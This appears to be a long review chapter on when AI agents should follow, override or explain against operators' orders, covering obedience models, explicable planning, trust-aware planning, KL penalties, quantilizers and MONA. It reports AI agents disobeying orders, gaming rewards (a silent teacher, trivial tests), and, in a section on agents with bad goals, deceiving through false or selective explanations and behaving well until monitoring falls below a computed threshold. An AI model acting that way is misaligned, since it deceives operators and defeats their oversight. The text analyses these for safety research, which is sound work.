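So far the operator has had the final decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, gave it to the agent instead. In their model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action depends on its features, such as distance flown, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

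P(order) ∝ exp(value of the ordered action / β)

When β is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action. When β is very large, the orders are random.

A robot that always obeys will carry out an operator's mistaken orders. A robot could instead infer what the operator cares about from all the orders so far, and do what best serves those preferences. Suppose an operator prefers either wide margins between aircraft or short routes, and gives the order that fits this preference 90 per cent of the time. The operator orders a wide margin in three similar conflicts and a short route in the fourth. If both preferences seemed equally likely at first, the odds are now 81 to 1 that the operator prefers wide margins, so the robot will treat the fourth order as a slip and keep the aircraft well apart.

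Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model that acts on its best estimate of a person's preferences does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. They also prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. In the long run, the robot that acts on its estimate follows an order only when the order is the best choice. If the person makes more mistakes, this robot has more to gain from disobeying, but it takes longer to learn what the person wants because the orders are less reliable evidence.

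All this depends on the robot's model including everything the person cares about. In the example, the operator may have ordered the short route because the aircraft was low on fuel. If the robot's model leaves out fuel, the robot will still conclude, just as confidently, that the order was a mistake. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the always-obedient robot.

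The paper also proposes a way for a robot to detect that its model of preferences is missing features. The robot first obeys every order and checks whether each one makes sense under some set of preferences that the model allows. If many don't, the model is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot that did this for its first ten orders did better when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

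Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Their model may make disobedience look better than it would be in a control room, because it counts only the value of each action and leaves out what operators lose when they can no longer be sure that an order will take effect. The robot in the model also cannot ask questions. A real agent puzzled by the fourth order could ask the operator, and would find out about the fuel.

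## Should an agent do what is expected, or do better and explain?

Operators sometimes stop a good plan because they are wrong about what the agent can do, what it has found out or what it is trying to achieve. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has studied what an agent should do when its best plan isn't the one its operator expects. The group's examples mostly involve robots, but the theory covers any agent whose plans someone else has to judge.

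### Two models of one task

In planning theory, a model lists everything a planner needs to find a plan, including the starting situation, the goal, and what each available action requires, changes and costs. The agent plans with its own model, and the operator judges the plan with another, which consists of the operator's beliefs about the agent and the task.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. An operator who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, move and put the block down. The robot's plan also includes tucking in its arm, which looks like wasted effort to the operator.

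Let C(plan, model) be the cost of a plan according to a model, and C*(model) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent's best plan looks wrong to the operator when:

C(agent's best plan, operator's model) > C*(operator's model)

If the operator believes that a plan is impossible, its cost in the operator's model is infinite.

The operator's model describes what the operator expects the agent to do, which may differ from what the operator would do. A controller who knows that an agent always turns aircraft early will expect an early turn, even if the controller would have waited. A plan can therefore be explicable, meaning close to what the operator expects, without being conformal. But people often expect a machine to have the same abilities they do. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving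 car that can change lanes safely with a sharp movement because it senses and steers better than a human driver. A passenger may think the movement reckless.

An agent whose best plan differs from the one its operator expects has three options. It can choose an explicable plan, which is close to optimal in the operator's model. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the operator's model can only guide this choice, because the plan the operator expects may be impossible for the agent or far too inefficient. The agent can instead keep its own best plan and tell the operator enough to show why it is best, which they call model reconciliation. Or it can compromise on a plan that is somewhat worse than its best but needs less explanation.

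To find a compromise, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have the agent choose the plan and explanation that minimise:

number of facts explained + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the agent's best plan)

Both costs are calculated from the agent's model, and after the explanation, the operator must see the plan as the lowest-cost one. If α is zero, the agent minimizes only the length of the explanation and picks the most explicable plan. If α is large, it picks its own best plan and the shortest explanation that supports it. A robot with a poor radio link would need a low α to keep its explanations short.

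In one example, a robot is inside a damaged building while its commander is outside with a map from before the disaster. The robot must photograph a particular spot, but rubble blocks the corridor the commander expects it to use. It could clear other rubble and take a similar route, which is slow but requires it to report only the blocked corridor. A quicker route leads through collapsed walls, but to justify it the robot would also have to report two new openings. Even the most explicable plan needs some explanation here, because the plan the commander expects is impossible.

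### How model reconciliation works

The agent first turns both models into lists of simple facts, such as "moving requires a tucked arm", and notes where they differ. In the Fetch example, the operator's model is missing three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, it also requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically.

The agent then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the operator's model that would make its own plan look best. For each set, it works out the best plan in the corrected model and checks whether its own plan is as good. It tries single corrections before pairs, and pairs before sets of three, so the first set that works is also the smallest. For Fetch, one correction is enough, because once the operator learns that moving requires a tucked arm, the plan with the extra step becomes the best one that works.

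Finally, the agent tells the operator only the facts in that set. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to doctors giving patients less detail than they give other doctors.

A short explanation can stop working when the operator learns more. Suppose the operator later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers it. The robot's plan will then seem to be missing a step. To prevent this, the agent can look for the smallest explanation that no later correction would undo. For Fetch, that explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it.

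Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems, creating an "operator" by randomly deleting parts of the agent's model. In a simulated Mars rover task, one or two facts out of ten were enough to justify the plan. In a delivery task, the agent had to disclose four or all five of the differences, so the search barely shortened the explanation, if at all. The search can also be slow, because ten differences give 1,024 possible models. One block-restacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A quicker approximate search is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan will look best after the explanation.

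### Do people understand these explanations?

The group tested the method on people in a mock search-and-rescue task in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical study with the same main title as the 2017 paper. First, 22 people took the robot's role. Each saw the real map, a route and a teammate's faulty map, and marked changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the route was valid and the best available. The twelve who had no other instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of them produced the kind of minimal explanation that the algorithm looks for.

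Participants mostly agreed that such corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the cost of their route with that of a specific alternative, which a list of corrected facts doesn't do.

In a second experiment, 27 people took the commander's role. Each of them saw 12 maps with a planned route and decided whether the route was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The researchers also warned them of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible. Participants who asked for explanations usually gave the right answer afterwards, and most of them strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

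This shows that people can follow explanations of this kind, but not that the explanations help them catch mistakes. When participants received a complete explanation of the robot's best plan, the right answer was always that the plan was the best one, so someone who simply believed the robot would have scored as well as someone who checked.

The researchers also compared the robot's best plans with compromises and explicable plans:

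| | Average plan cost | Facts in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot's best plan** | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| **Compromise** | 8.5 | 1 |
| **Explicable plan** | 16 | None |

The explicable plans cost about three times as much as the best ones. Participants asked for explanations of the explicable plans less often, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. The theory assumes that the operator can plan as well as the agent, in which case an expected plan would never need explaining.

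Participants asked for explanations of compromise plans about as often as they did for the best plans, because both looked wrong on their maps. Compromises made the explanations shorter but did not make people less likely to want one. This result is based on only 25 compromise plans. The study does not explain why it reports request rates for 447 plans when 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324.

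Compromises can also mislead the operator, a drawback that the cost figures don't show. The agent knows of a better plan but explains just enough to make its chosen plan look like the best one. Everything it tells the operator may be true, but the operator still wrongly believes that the chosen plan is the best.

### When does it pay to say nothing?

An agent can also follow its best plan without explaining it and risk being stopped. Suppose a robot's operator expects it to take a route that costs 16. A shorter route costs 10, but the operator believes it costs 20. Explaining the difference costs 2. If the robot doesn't explain and the operator stops it, the stop adds 20 to the cost of the route. Let m be the chance that the operator is watching and stops it.

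| | Route | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected route** | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| **Short route, explained** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Short route, unexplained** | 10 | 20m | 10 + 20m |

Saying nothing is better than explaining only if 10 + 20m is less than 12, that is, when m is below 0.1. If the robot can't explain, it should take the short route when m is below 0.3 and the expected route when m is higher. Explaining is worthwhile as long as it adds less than the 6 units that the short route saves.

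A compromise can also take the least total effort. Suppose the explanation for the short route consists of two facts, and a third route takes 12 units of effort but requires explaining only one of them. If each fact takes 1 unit to explain, the short route is still best, with a total of 12 against 13 for the compromise. But if the connection is poor and each fact takes 3 units, the short route and the expected route both total 16, while the compromise totals 15.

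### Trust-aware planning

An agent's chance of being stopped depends partly on how much the operator trusts it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to a series of tasks in which the robot's behaviour changes the operator's trust, and trust changes how often the operator watches. Trust is divided into levels and rises by one level if the robot does what the operator expects. If the robot does something unexpected while nobody is watching, trust also rises, because the operator sees only that the robot reached the goal. If the operator sees the unexpected plan, trust may stay the same or fall, and the operator is likely to stop the robot.

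If w is the chance that the operator is watching, an unexpected plan has an expected cost of:

(1 − w) × cost of the whole plan + w × (cost up to the stop + penalty for not finishing)

The robot then calculates which kind of plan to use at each trust level to keep total costs low over all future tasks, with later costs counting for less. The result is usually to do what is expected while trust is low and switch to its own best plan when trust is high. An expected plan can be the one the operator had in mind or one the robot has explained, whichever has the lower cost.

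Participants who were not working with the trust-aware robot watched about 72 per cent of the time at the lowest trust level and 64, 52 and 23 per cent at successively higher levels, which gives rough figures for w. Suppose the operator in the route example watches at these rates and stops every unexpected plan they see. If the robot cannot explain itself, the short route has an average cost of about 20.5 at the third trust level and 14.7 at the fourth, compared with 16 for the expected route. The robot should therefore take the expected route until trust reaches the highest level. If the operator then catches it taking the short route, trust drops a level and the robot has to take the expected route once to recover. Including these recoveries, its long-run average cost is about 14.9 per task, 7 per cent less than if it always took the expected route.

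If a robot could explain its route at a penalty of 2, its total penalty would be only 12 every time, so it would have no reason to stay silent even at the highest trust level. Trust is useful to the agent in this example only because it cannot explain its route.

### The trust experiment

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly engineering and computer science students, to supervise a simulated office robot for ten rounds. The study compared four versions of the robot. The trust-aware version did what was expected at the two lower trust levels and followed its own best plan at the two higher ones. Of the other three, one always did what was expected, one always followed its own best plan, and one chose between the two at random.

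In each round, participants either watched the robot or earned 100 points by labelling images. Whichever they chose, they gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. If they were watching and stopped the robot, they got 50 instead. Watching was therefore worthwhile only for someone who thought the robot would fail more than 40 per cent of the time.

After each round, participants filled in a four-item version of Muir's trust questionnaire, which covers predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, split the scale into four levels, and assigned one task to each level. They excluded people who watched three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these participants had seen too little of the robot. This may have removed some of the people who trusted the robot most.

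In the last round, average trust was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one (p = 0.032) and 0.39 for the one that always followed its own best plan (p = 0.0008). Trust grew fastest with the robot that always did what was expected, though not significantly faster than with the trust-aware robot (p = 0.149). With only 28 people in that comparison, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

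The average total cost, including the time participants spent watching, was 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the one that always did what was expected. The reported test statistic for this comparison (t = 9.63) doesn't fit the reported standard deviations, which imply a value of about 4 at most, although that would still be significant.

Most of the gap probably comes from the fourth task, which the robot performed when trust was highest. In the first three tasks, the robot's best plan had a cost of 6 to 8, and the expected plan had a cost of 8 to 17. In the fourth, the best plan had a cost of 19 and the expected plan had a cost of 500, so repeating the expected plan six times would bring the total to 3,000. The experiment shows that a robot can greatly reduce its costs by not following expected plans with absurdly high costs, but the size of the reduction depends on how high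 the designers set those costs.

The fourth task also made unexpected behaviour easier to accept. In the other three, the robot's best plan looked impossible on the participant's map, while in the fourth it only looked longer than necessary. Trust and the type of task changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of people's tolerance for a strange plan came from trust alone. The robots never explained anything, so the study did not test whether explaining works better than building trust.

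### Does the agent know what the operator believes?

All of these methods require the agent to know the operator's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this to concentrate on explanations, and Zahedi and colleagues also assume that the robot can find out how much the operator trusts it, for example by asking. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that in settings such as factories and mission planning, designers can build the operator's model from established procedures. This is plausible where everyone follows the same procedure. But MAHALO's personal models did not reliably match controllers' own solutions even though each controller had solved the same conflict six times, and it is even harder to work out what a controller believes.

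Explaining can turn out worse than taking the expected route if the robot guesses wrong about the operator's concern. Suppose the robot thinks the operator is avoiding the short route because of a locked door, so it explains that the door is open. If the operator is worried about a cracked ceiling instead, the explanation doesn't help and the operator stops the robot. The total cost is 10 + 2 + 20 = 32, twice that of the expected route.

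One solution is to let the operator ask the questions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats each question as a new constraint on the plan. If the operator asks why the robot isn't using the main corridor, the planner can make a plan that uses it and show that the plan cost is 16 instead of 10. The agent doesn't have to guess which alternative the operator has in mind, and the operator can notice if the agent's answer is based on a mistake.

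The agent's model can be wrong too, and reconciliation doesn't test for this. Each correction moves the operator's model towards the agent's. If the operator has just heard that the ceiling of the short route is about to collapse and the robot hasn't, the robot will still "correct" the operator's belief that the route is a bad choice. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the operator to respond by negotiating and updating the robot's model, but their algorithm handles only the robot's side of the conversation.

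Disagreements about goals are also hard to resolve by explanation. The agent can make its plan look sensible by telling the operator its goal, but the operator may still not want that goal pursued. In MAHALO, learning exactly what separation distance the agent was aiming for sometimes made controllers like its advice less, even though they may have understood the agent perfectly.

An agent that does what a misinformed operator expects can also cause harm. An operator who doesn't know that a corridor is full of gas may expect the robot to use it. Later work on explicable planning therefore adds a safety limit set by an expert, and the agent looks for the plan closest to the operator's expectations within that limit. This would rule out the corridor if the robot knew about the gas and the limit covered it, but it can't protect against a danger that both the expert and the agent have overlooked.

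### Trust as cover for a bad plan

Trust-aware planning and Westin's idea of conforming at first and shifting to better strategies later have the same weakness. The trust an agent earns by following expected plans is poor evidence about whether its unexpected plans are good.

Zahedi and colleagues respond that they assume the robot's model is correct, in which case the operator loses nothing by not watching. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and suggest giving the robot some uncertainty about its model and a large penalty for failing while nobody is watching. The robot would then have a reason not to build the operator's complete trust.

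In the route example, suppose that 1 per cent of the robot's plans contain a serious mistake, which carries a penalty of 1,000 if nobody is watching and none if somebody is. At the highest trust level, where the operator watches 23 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is about 7.7 per task. At the lowest level it is about 2.8. The difference of 4.9 is much more than the robot saves by taking the short route silently, so it would do better with an operator who still watched most of the time. But a robot that is wrongly certain of its model will put the chance of a mistake at zero, so the penalty will have no effect.

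Operators may also stop noticing strange behaviour because they have seen it before. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, assume that an unexpected plan surprises people less each time a robot repeats it, and that they may eventually ignore it. If each repetition causes 90 per cent as much surprise as the one before, the total over ten repetitions is about 6.5 times the surprise of the first, rather than ten times. A robot that will repeat a task many times therefore has less reason to avoid unexpected plans. Getting used to a plan is harmless if the plan is good, but an operator who has got used to a bad one will probably not stop it.

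As an alternative to relying on trust, the same paper suggests changing the surroundings so that people expect the agent's best plan. In its example, restaurant customers expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, but the robot can only go around them. Barriers make it obvious that the robot has to take the longer way. In the route example, if a change costing 100 made the operator expect the short route, the savings would cover that cost after 17 trips, compared with always taking the route the operator originally expected. Designers could take this too far. Kulkarni and colleagues note that a robot in a cage is perfectly explicable but can't do its job.

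### Could an agent with bad goals use the same methods?

An agent that knows what its operator believes can also deceive. Model reconciliation allows only corrections that are true according to the agent's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the agent could give explanations it knows to be false. It would often have a reason to, because a lie can be shorter than the truth. In the route example, the true explanation takes two statements. If the operator knew of no other good route, the robot would need only one false statement, that the expected route was blocked.

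The group has considered whether such lies could be acceptable. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a survey that asked people about a rescue worker who falsely tells a teammate that a door is blocked, which explains the plan more quickly than the real reason would. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat more healthily. An operator who knows that an agent tells such lies can no longer rely on any of its explanations, even if the lies may seem harmless.

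An agent can mislead without lying by leaving things out. The search for the shortest explanation picks the facts that make the agent's plan look best. If the agent's cost function ignores the risk of a collapsing ceiling, cracks in the ceiling don't affect which plan the agent ranks best, so they will never appear in the explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations may be equally short and that people value some more than others. An agent with bad goals could choose the one its operator is least likely to question.

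An agent with bad goals can also use the calculation behind trust-aware planning. Suppose it gains 10 when it does something its operator would forbid and isn't stopped, and loses 20 when the operator stops it. If the operator monitors it with probability m, its expected gain is 10 × (1 − m) − 20m, which is positive only if m is below one third. With the monitoring rates from the trust experiment, it would behave well at the three lower trust levels and misbehave at the highest. Until it reached the highest level, its record would look the same as that of an agent with good goals.

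Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people and companies can "weaponize" trust, and argue that designers should build agents that understand people's beliefs and values without exploiting them. But an operator cannot check from the agent's plans and explanations whether its designers have done this.

Operators can partly protect themselves by checking a fixed share of tasks at random, however well the agent has done so far. If they check more than a third, the agent in the last example can expect to lose by misbehaving. In the route example, checking more than one task in ten is enough to make explaining a better choice than staying silent. Random checks work only if the operator can recognise a bad plan when watching it and the agent can't tell which tasks the operator will check.

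## Does keeping an agent close to human behaviour make it safe?

Designers who doubt that operators will recognise a bad plan can train the agent to do only what a trusted person might do. The agent then learns precautions that its designers never thought to list. If experienced controllers never steer aircraft into storms, for example, an agent that acts like them shouldn't either, even if it has no rule about storms and nobody is watching.

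Keeping an agent close to a trusted person's behaviour is conformance rather than explicable planning, but it is meant to make the agent safe rather than accepted, and the trusted person need not be the operator. An agent that copied the person exactly would produce no better plans, so designers usually let it depart a little from human behaviour and try to limit how far.

### A penalty for unusual actions

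Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward, a score that its designers calculate from its actions and their results. The score usually leaves out something they care about. An agent rewarded only for short routes may learn to send aircraft through narrow gaps between storms. Designers can discourage this by choosing a base policy, a pattern of behaviour they trust, and training the agent to maximise:

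expected reward − β × KL(agent's policy ‖ base policy)

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities depart from the base policy's:

KL(agent ‖ base) = Σ P(action | agent) × ln[P(action | agent) / P(action | base)]

The sum is over all possible actions, and the result is in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

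The best policy for this objective has a well-known form, which Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, restate:

P(action | agent) ∝ P(action | base) × exp(reward / β)

The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and this one, so it is highest when the two policies are identical.

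Suppose controllers resolve a certain kind of conflict in three ways, and the reward counts only the distance saved:

| Action | Base policy | Reward | Agent with β = 1 | Agent with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Turn A behind B** | 90% | 1 | 73.9% | 2.5% |
| **Turn B early** | 9% | 2 | 20.1% | 13.8% |
| **Steer A between two storms** | 1% | 3 | 6.1% | 83.7% |

If controllers never steered between storms, the agent wouldn't either, whatever the reward. But an action they take occasionally carries only a small penalty. An agent that always chooses an action with a base probability of 1 per cent has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. It scores better than an agent that copies the controllers if the action's reward beats their average by more than 4.6β. Always choosing an action they take once in a million times gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, only three times as much. An agent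 can also choose a rare action some of the time, and a limit of 1 nat allows it to take a one-in-a-million action in about 9.5 per cent of cases.

Other ways of measuring closeness can be worse. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 5 per cent, the agent could, one time in 20, do something that the base policy never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly.

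Developers of language models have often used the KL penalty when training a model to give answers that people rate highly. The base policy is then the model before this training, when it had only learned to predict text. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers sometimes omit the explicit penalty, but the model usually still stays close to its starting point because training stops early. This tendency doesn't limit any particular action.

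### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting every action separately. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. Because the actions it keeps have a total base probability of q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

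P(action | quantilizer) ≤ P(action | base) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action causes and adding up over all actions gives the safety bound:

expected harm of quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of base policy

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the base policy's. If controllers' usual choices lead to an accident in one conflict per million, the quantilizer's choices lead to an accident in at most one per 10,000. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful to get this bound. But if the base policy caused accidents in 2 per cent of cases, the bound would be 200 per cent, which gives no protection.

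Suppose that controllers choose each of 10,000 plans equally often, and that one plan is catastrophic but earns the highest reward because the reward leaves out what is wrong with it. Controllers pick that plan one time in 10,000, while an agent that maximises reward picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it one time in 100, which is 100 times as often as the controllers do.

That quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base policy. An agent limited to the same KL divergence could choose the catastrophic plan about 57 per cent of the time. KL divergence is an average, so the agent can stay within the limit by keeping close to the base policy in its ordinary actions and departing sharply from it in one extraordinary action.

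Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of performance. Suppose the reward can overstate how good an action is but never understate it, and that it overstates the demonstrators' actions by no more than k on average. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least:

expected reward − k/q

Suppose k is 0.05, and the best tenth of the demonstrators' plans average a reward of 8, while the best hundredth average 9. Choosing from the best tenth guarantees 7.5, but choosing from the best hundredth guarantees only 4. Being more selective can therefore lower the guarantee even as the average reward rises. No other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions. If the reward can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only copying the demonstrators guarantees anything.

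Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games whose rewards could be earned without doing the intended task. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned over until it fell. Quantilizers did better than the ordinary learner at the intended task in all three games. They substantially beat plain imitation only in the robot game, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two, a driving game and a pinball game, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey overstates these results in the abstract, writing that quantilization outperformed the baselines. Of the three games, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilizers may have fallen short because they learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, and so only approximated the policy that the theory describes.

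The bound also weakens quickly if the agent makes several decisions. If it uses q = 0.01 for each of three steps, a particular sequence can become a million times as likely as under the base policy. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, but then they need to know how likely a person is to produce each plan.

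Another worry is that an agent told to do well enough, but not as well as possible, might build a second agent that maximises reward. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if doing so would be very unusual under the base policy. The reply is weaker if the people the agent learned from often hand hard problems to optimising software.

### When the base policy is only a prediction

Both methods assume that designers know how likely a trusted person is to take each action. In practice, designers have a model that predicts the person's actions from examples. Cohen and colleagues argue that using such a model makes the KL penalty unreliable for controlling a capable agent.

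Part of the problem is that KL divergence is different in each direction. Training penalises a predictor heavily for giving a low probability to something the person does, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something the person never does. Suppose a controller never switches off the conflict alarm, and the predictor gives switching it off a probability of 1 per cent. KL(controller ‖ predictor) is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the predictor scores very well. An agent that copies the predictor incurs no penalty. But KL(agent ‖ controller) is infinite, because the agent sometimes switches off the alarm, which the controller never does.

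If the situation is familiar, more examples will lower the 1 per cent. In a new situation, the examples are little guide to what the person would do, so a careful predictor has to keep many possibilities open. An agent can then search these for the one with the highest reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis might be that the controller is always careful. Another might be that the controller is careful until two particular radar stations fail on the same night, and from then on does whatever maximises the agent's reward. If those stations have never failed together, both hypotheses have predicted every past action equally well, so past data can't distinguish them, and the second has less weight only because its program is longer.

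The program may not be much longer, because "maximise this reward" is a short instruction even if the resulting behaviour is complicated. If it takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first. Once the radar stations fail, the agent can pursue its reward for the rest of its working life with a total divergence of about 14 nats (ln 2²⁰). The total doesn't grow with time, because only the switch adds to it.

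Collecting more examples helps very little. When more kinds of event have already happened, the agent has to wait for a more complex new event, one that takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

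A similar objection applies to quantilizers, because the bound on their harm is a multiple of the predictor's harm, not the controller's. Suppose a controller would cause an accident in one conflict per 100,000, but the predictor of that controller would cause one per 1,000 in unfamiliar traffic. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then cause an accident in one conflict in ten without exceeding the bound.

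An ideal predictor of this kind would need unlimited computing power, so no real system is one. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They still think the failure of such a careful reasoner is a reason to expect trouble as real predictors become more careful and open-minded.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, generated the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. The agent received a reward of up to 1 for each of the student's replies, based on a second model's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, rather than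 a penalty for each nat.

The agents learned to say nothing, because when the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Agents with a budget of 20 nats used much of it at the start of the conversation. After that, the base policy predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. Agents with 10 nats managed this less reliably.

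A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the base policy would produce once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond with repeated silence to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base policy but was more than 10 nats from the people it was meant to resemble.

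Another language model compared pairs of conversations and chose the base policy's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of them, and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent. Making conversations longer without raising the total budget didn't bring the agents closer to normal behaviour. Empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Under a fixed total budget, the average divergence per token falls as conversations get longer, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total.

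The experiment supports part of the argument, because the predictor allowed a simple behaviour that people rarely show, and training exploited this. But the experiment didn't test the claim that reward-seeking behaviour is easy to reach because its description is short, since silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward. Mixtral also learned from many kinds of text, presumably including blank forms and broken transcripts, so it wasn't predicting one trusted teacher. The analysis covers only six trained agents, and the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

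### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues describe the ordinary penalty as enforcing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", with the weakness that the predictor often doesn't know what the person wouldn't do. They propose a more cautious rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their predictor keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. Suppose three hypotheses about a controller are equally plausible:

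| | Turn A | Turn B | Switch off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypothesis 1** | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| **Hypothesis 2** | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| **Hypothesis 3** | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| **Ordinary prediction (average)** | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| **Cautious prediction (minimum)** | 60% | 10% | 0% |

The ordinary prediction leaves a 5 per cent chance of switching off the alarm, which an agent could exploit. The cautious prediction gives this action zero probability because one plausible hypothesis does. Its probabilities add up to only 70 per cent, so the agent asks a person for help the remaining 30 per cent of the time. It therefore asks most often when the hypotheses disagree, which is likely in unfamiliar situations.

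If the true description of the person is in the set, the cautious prediction never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays close to the prediction is then at least as close to the person, and if its KL budget is finite, it can't do anything the person would never do. The designers can keep more hypotheses so that the true description stays in the set with whatever probability they choose, but the agent will then ask for help more often. An earlier result shows that requests eventually become rare, but doesn't put a limit on their total number.

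Nobody has tested this, because nobody knows how to compute the cautious prediction efficiently. Training several predictors and taking the lowest probability might be a start. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach when a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the predictors could make the same error. They also expect the method to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

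### Approval one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method meant to ensure that an agent learns only long-term plans that make sense to a human overseer. The method doesn't compare the agent's actions with a person's. It is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy whose steps work only in combination.

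Suppose an agent earns a reward for every conflict it resolves. It could turn one aircraft towards another and then collect the reward for separating them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the first turn because of the reward that follows:

value of a step = reward now + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the future rewards with the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be:

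value of a step = reward now + overseer's approval

An overseer who sees no point in turning one aircraft towards another will not approve the turn, and the reward that the turn would bring later no longer counts in its favour. The overseer doesn't have to notice that the agent is setting up a trick.

MONA limits an agent to plans that the overseer can understand, because a step that helps for reasons the overseer can't see gets no extra approval, so training doesn't favour it. But the overseer only has to judge plans, not invent them, so a MONA agent can still do better than one that imitates people.

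Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its code earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

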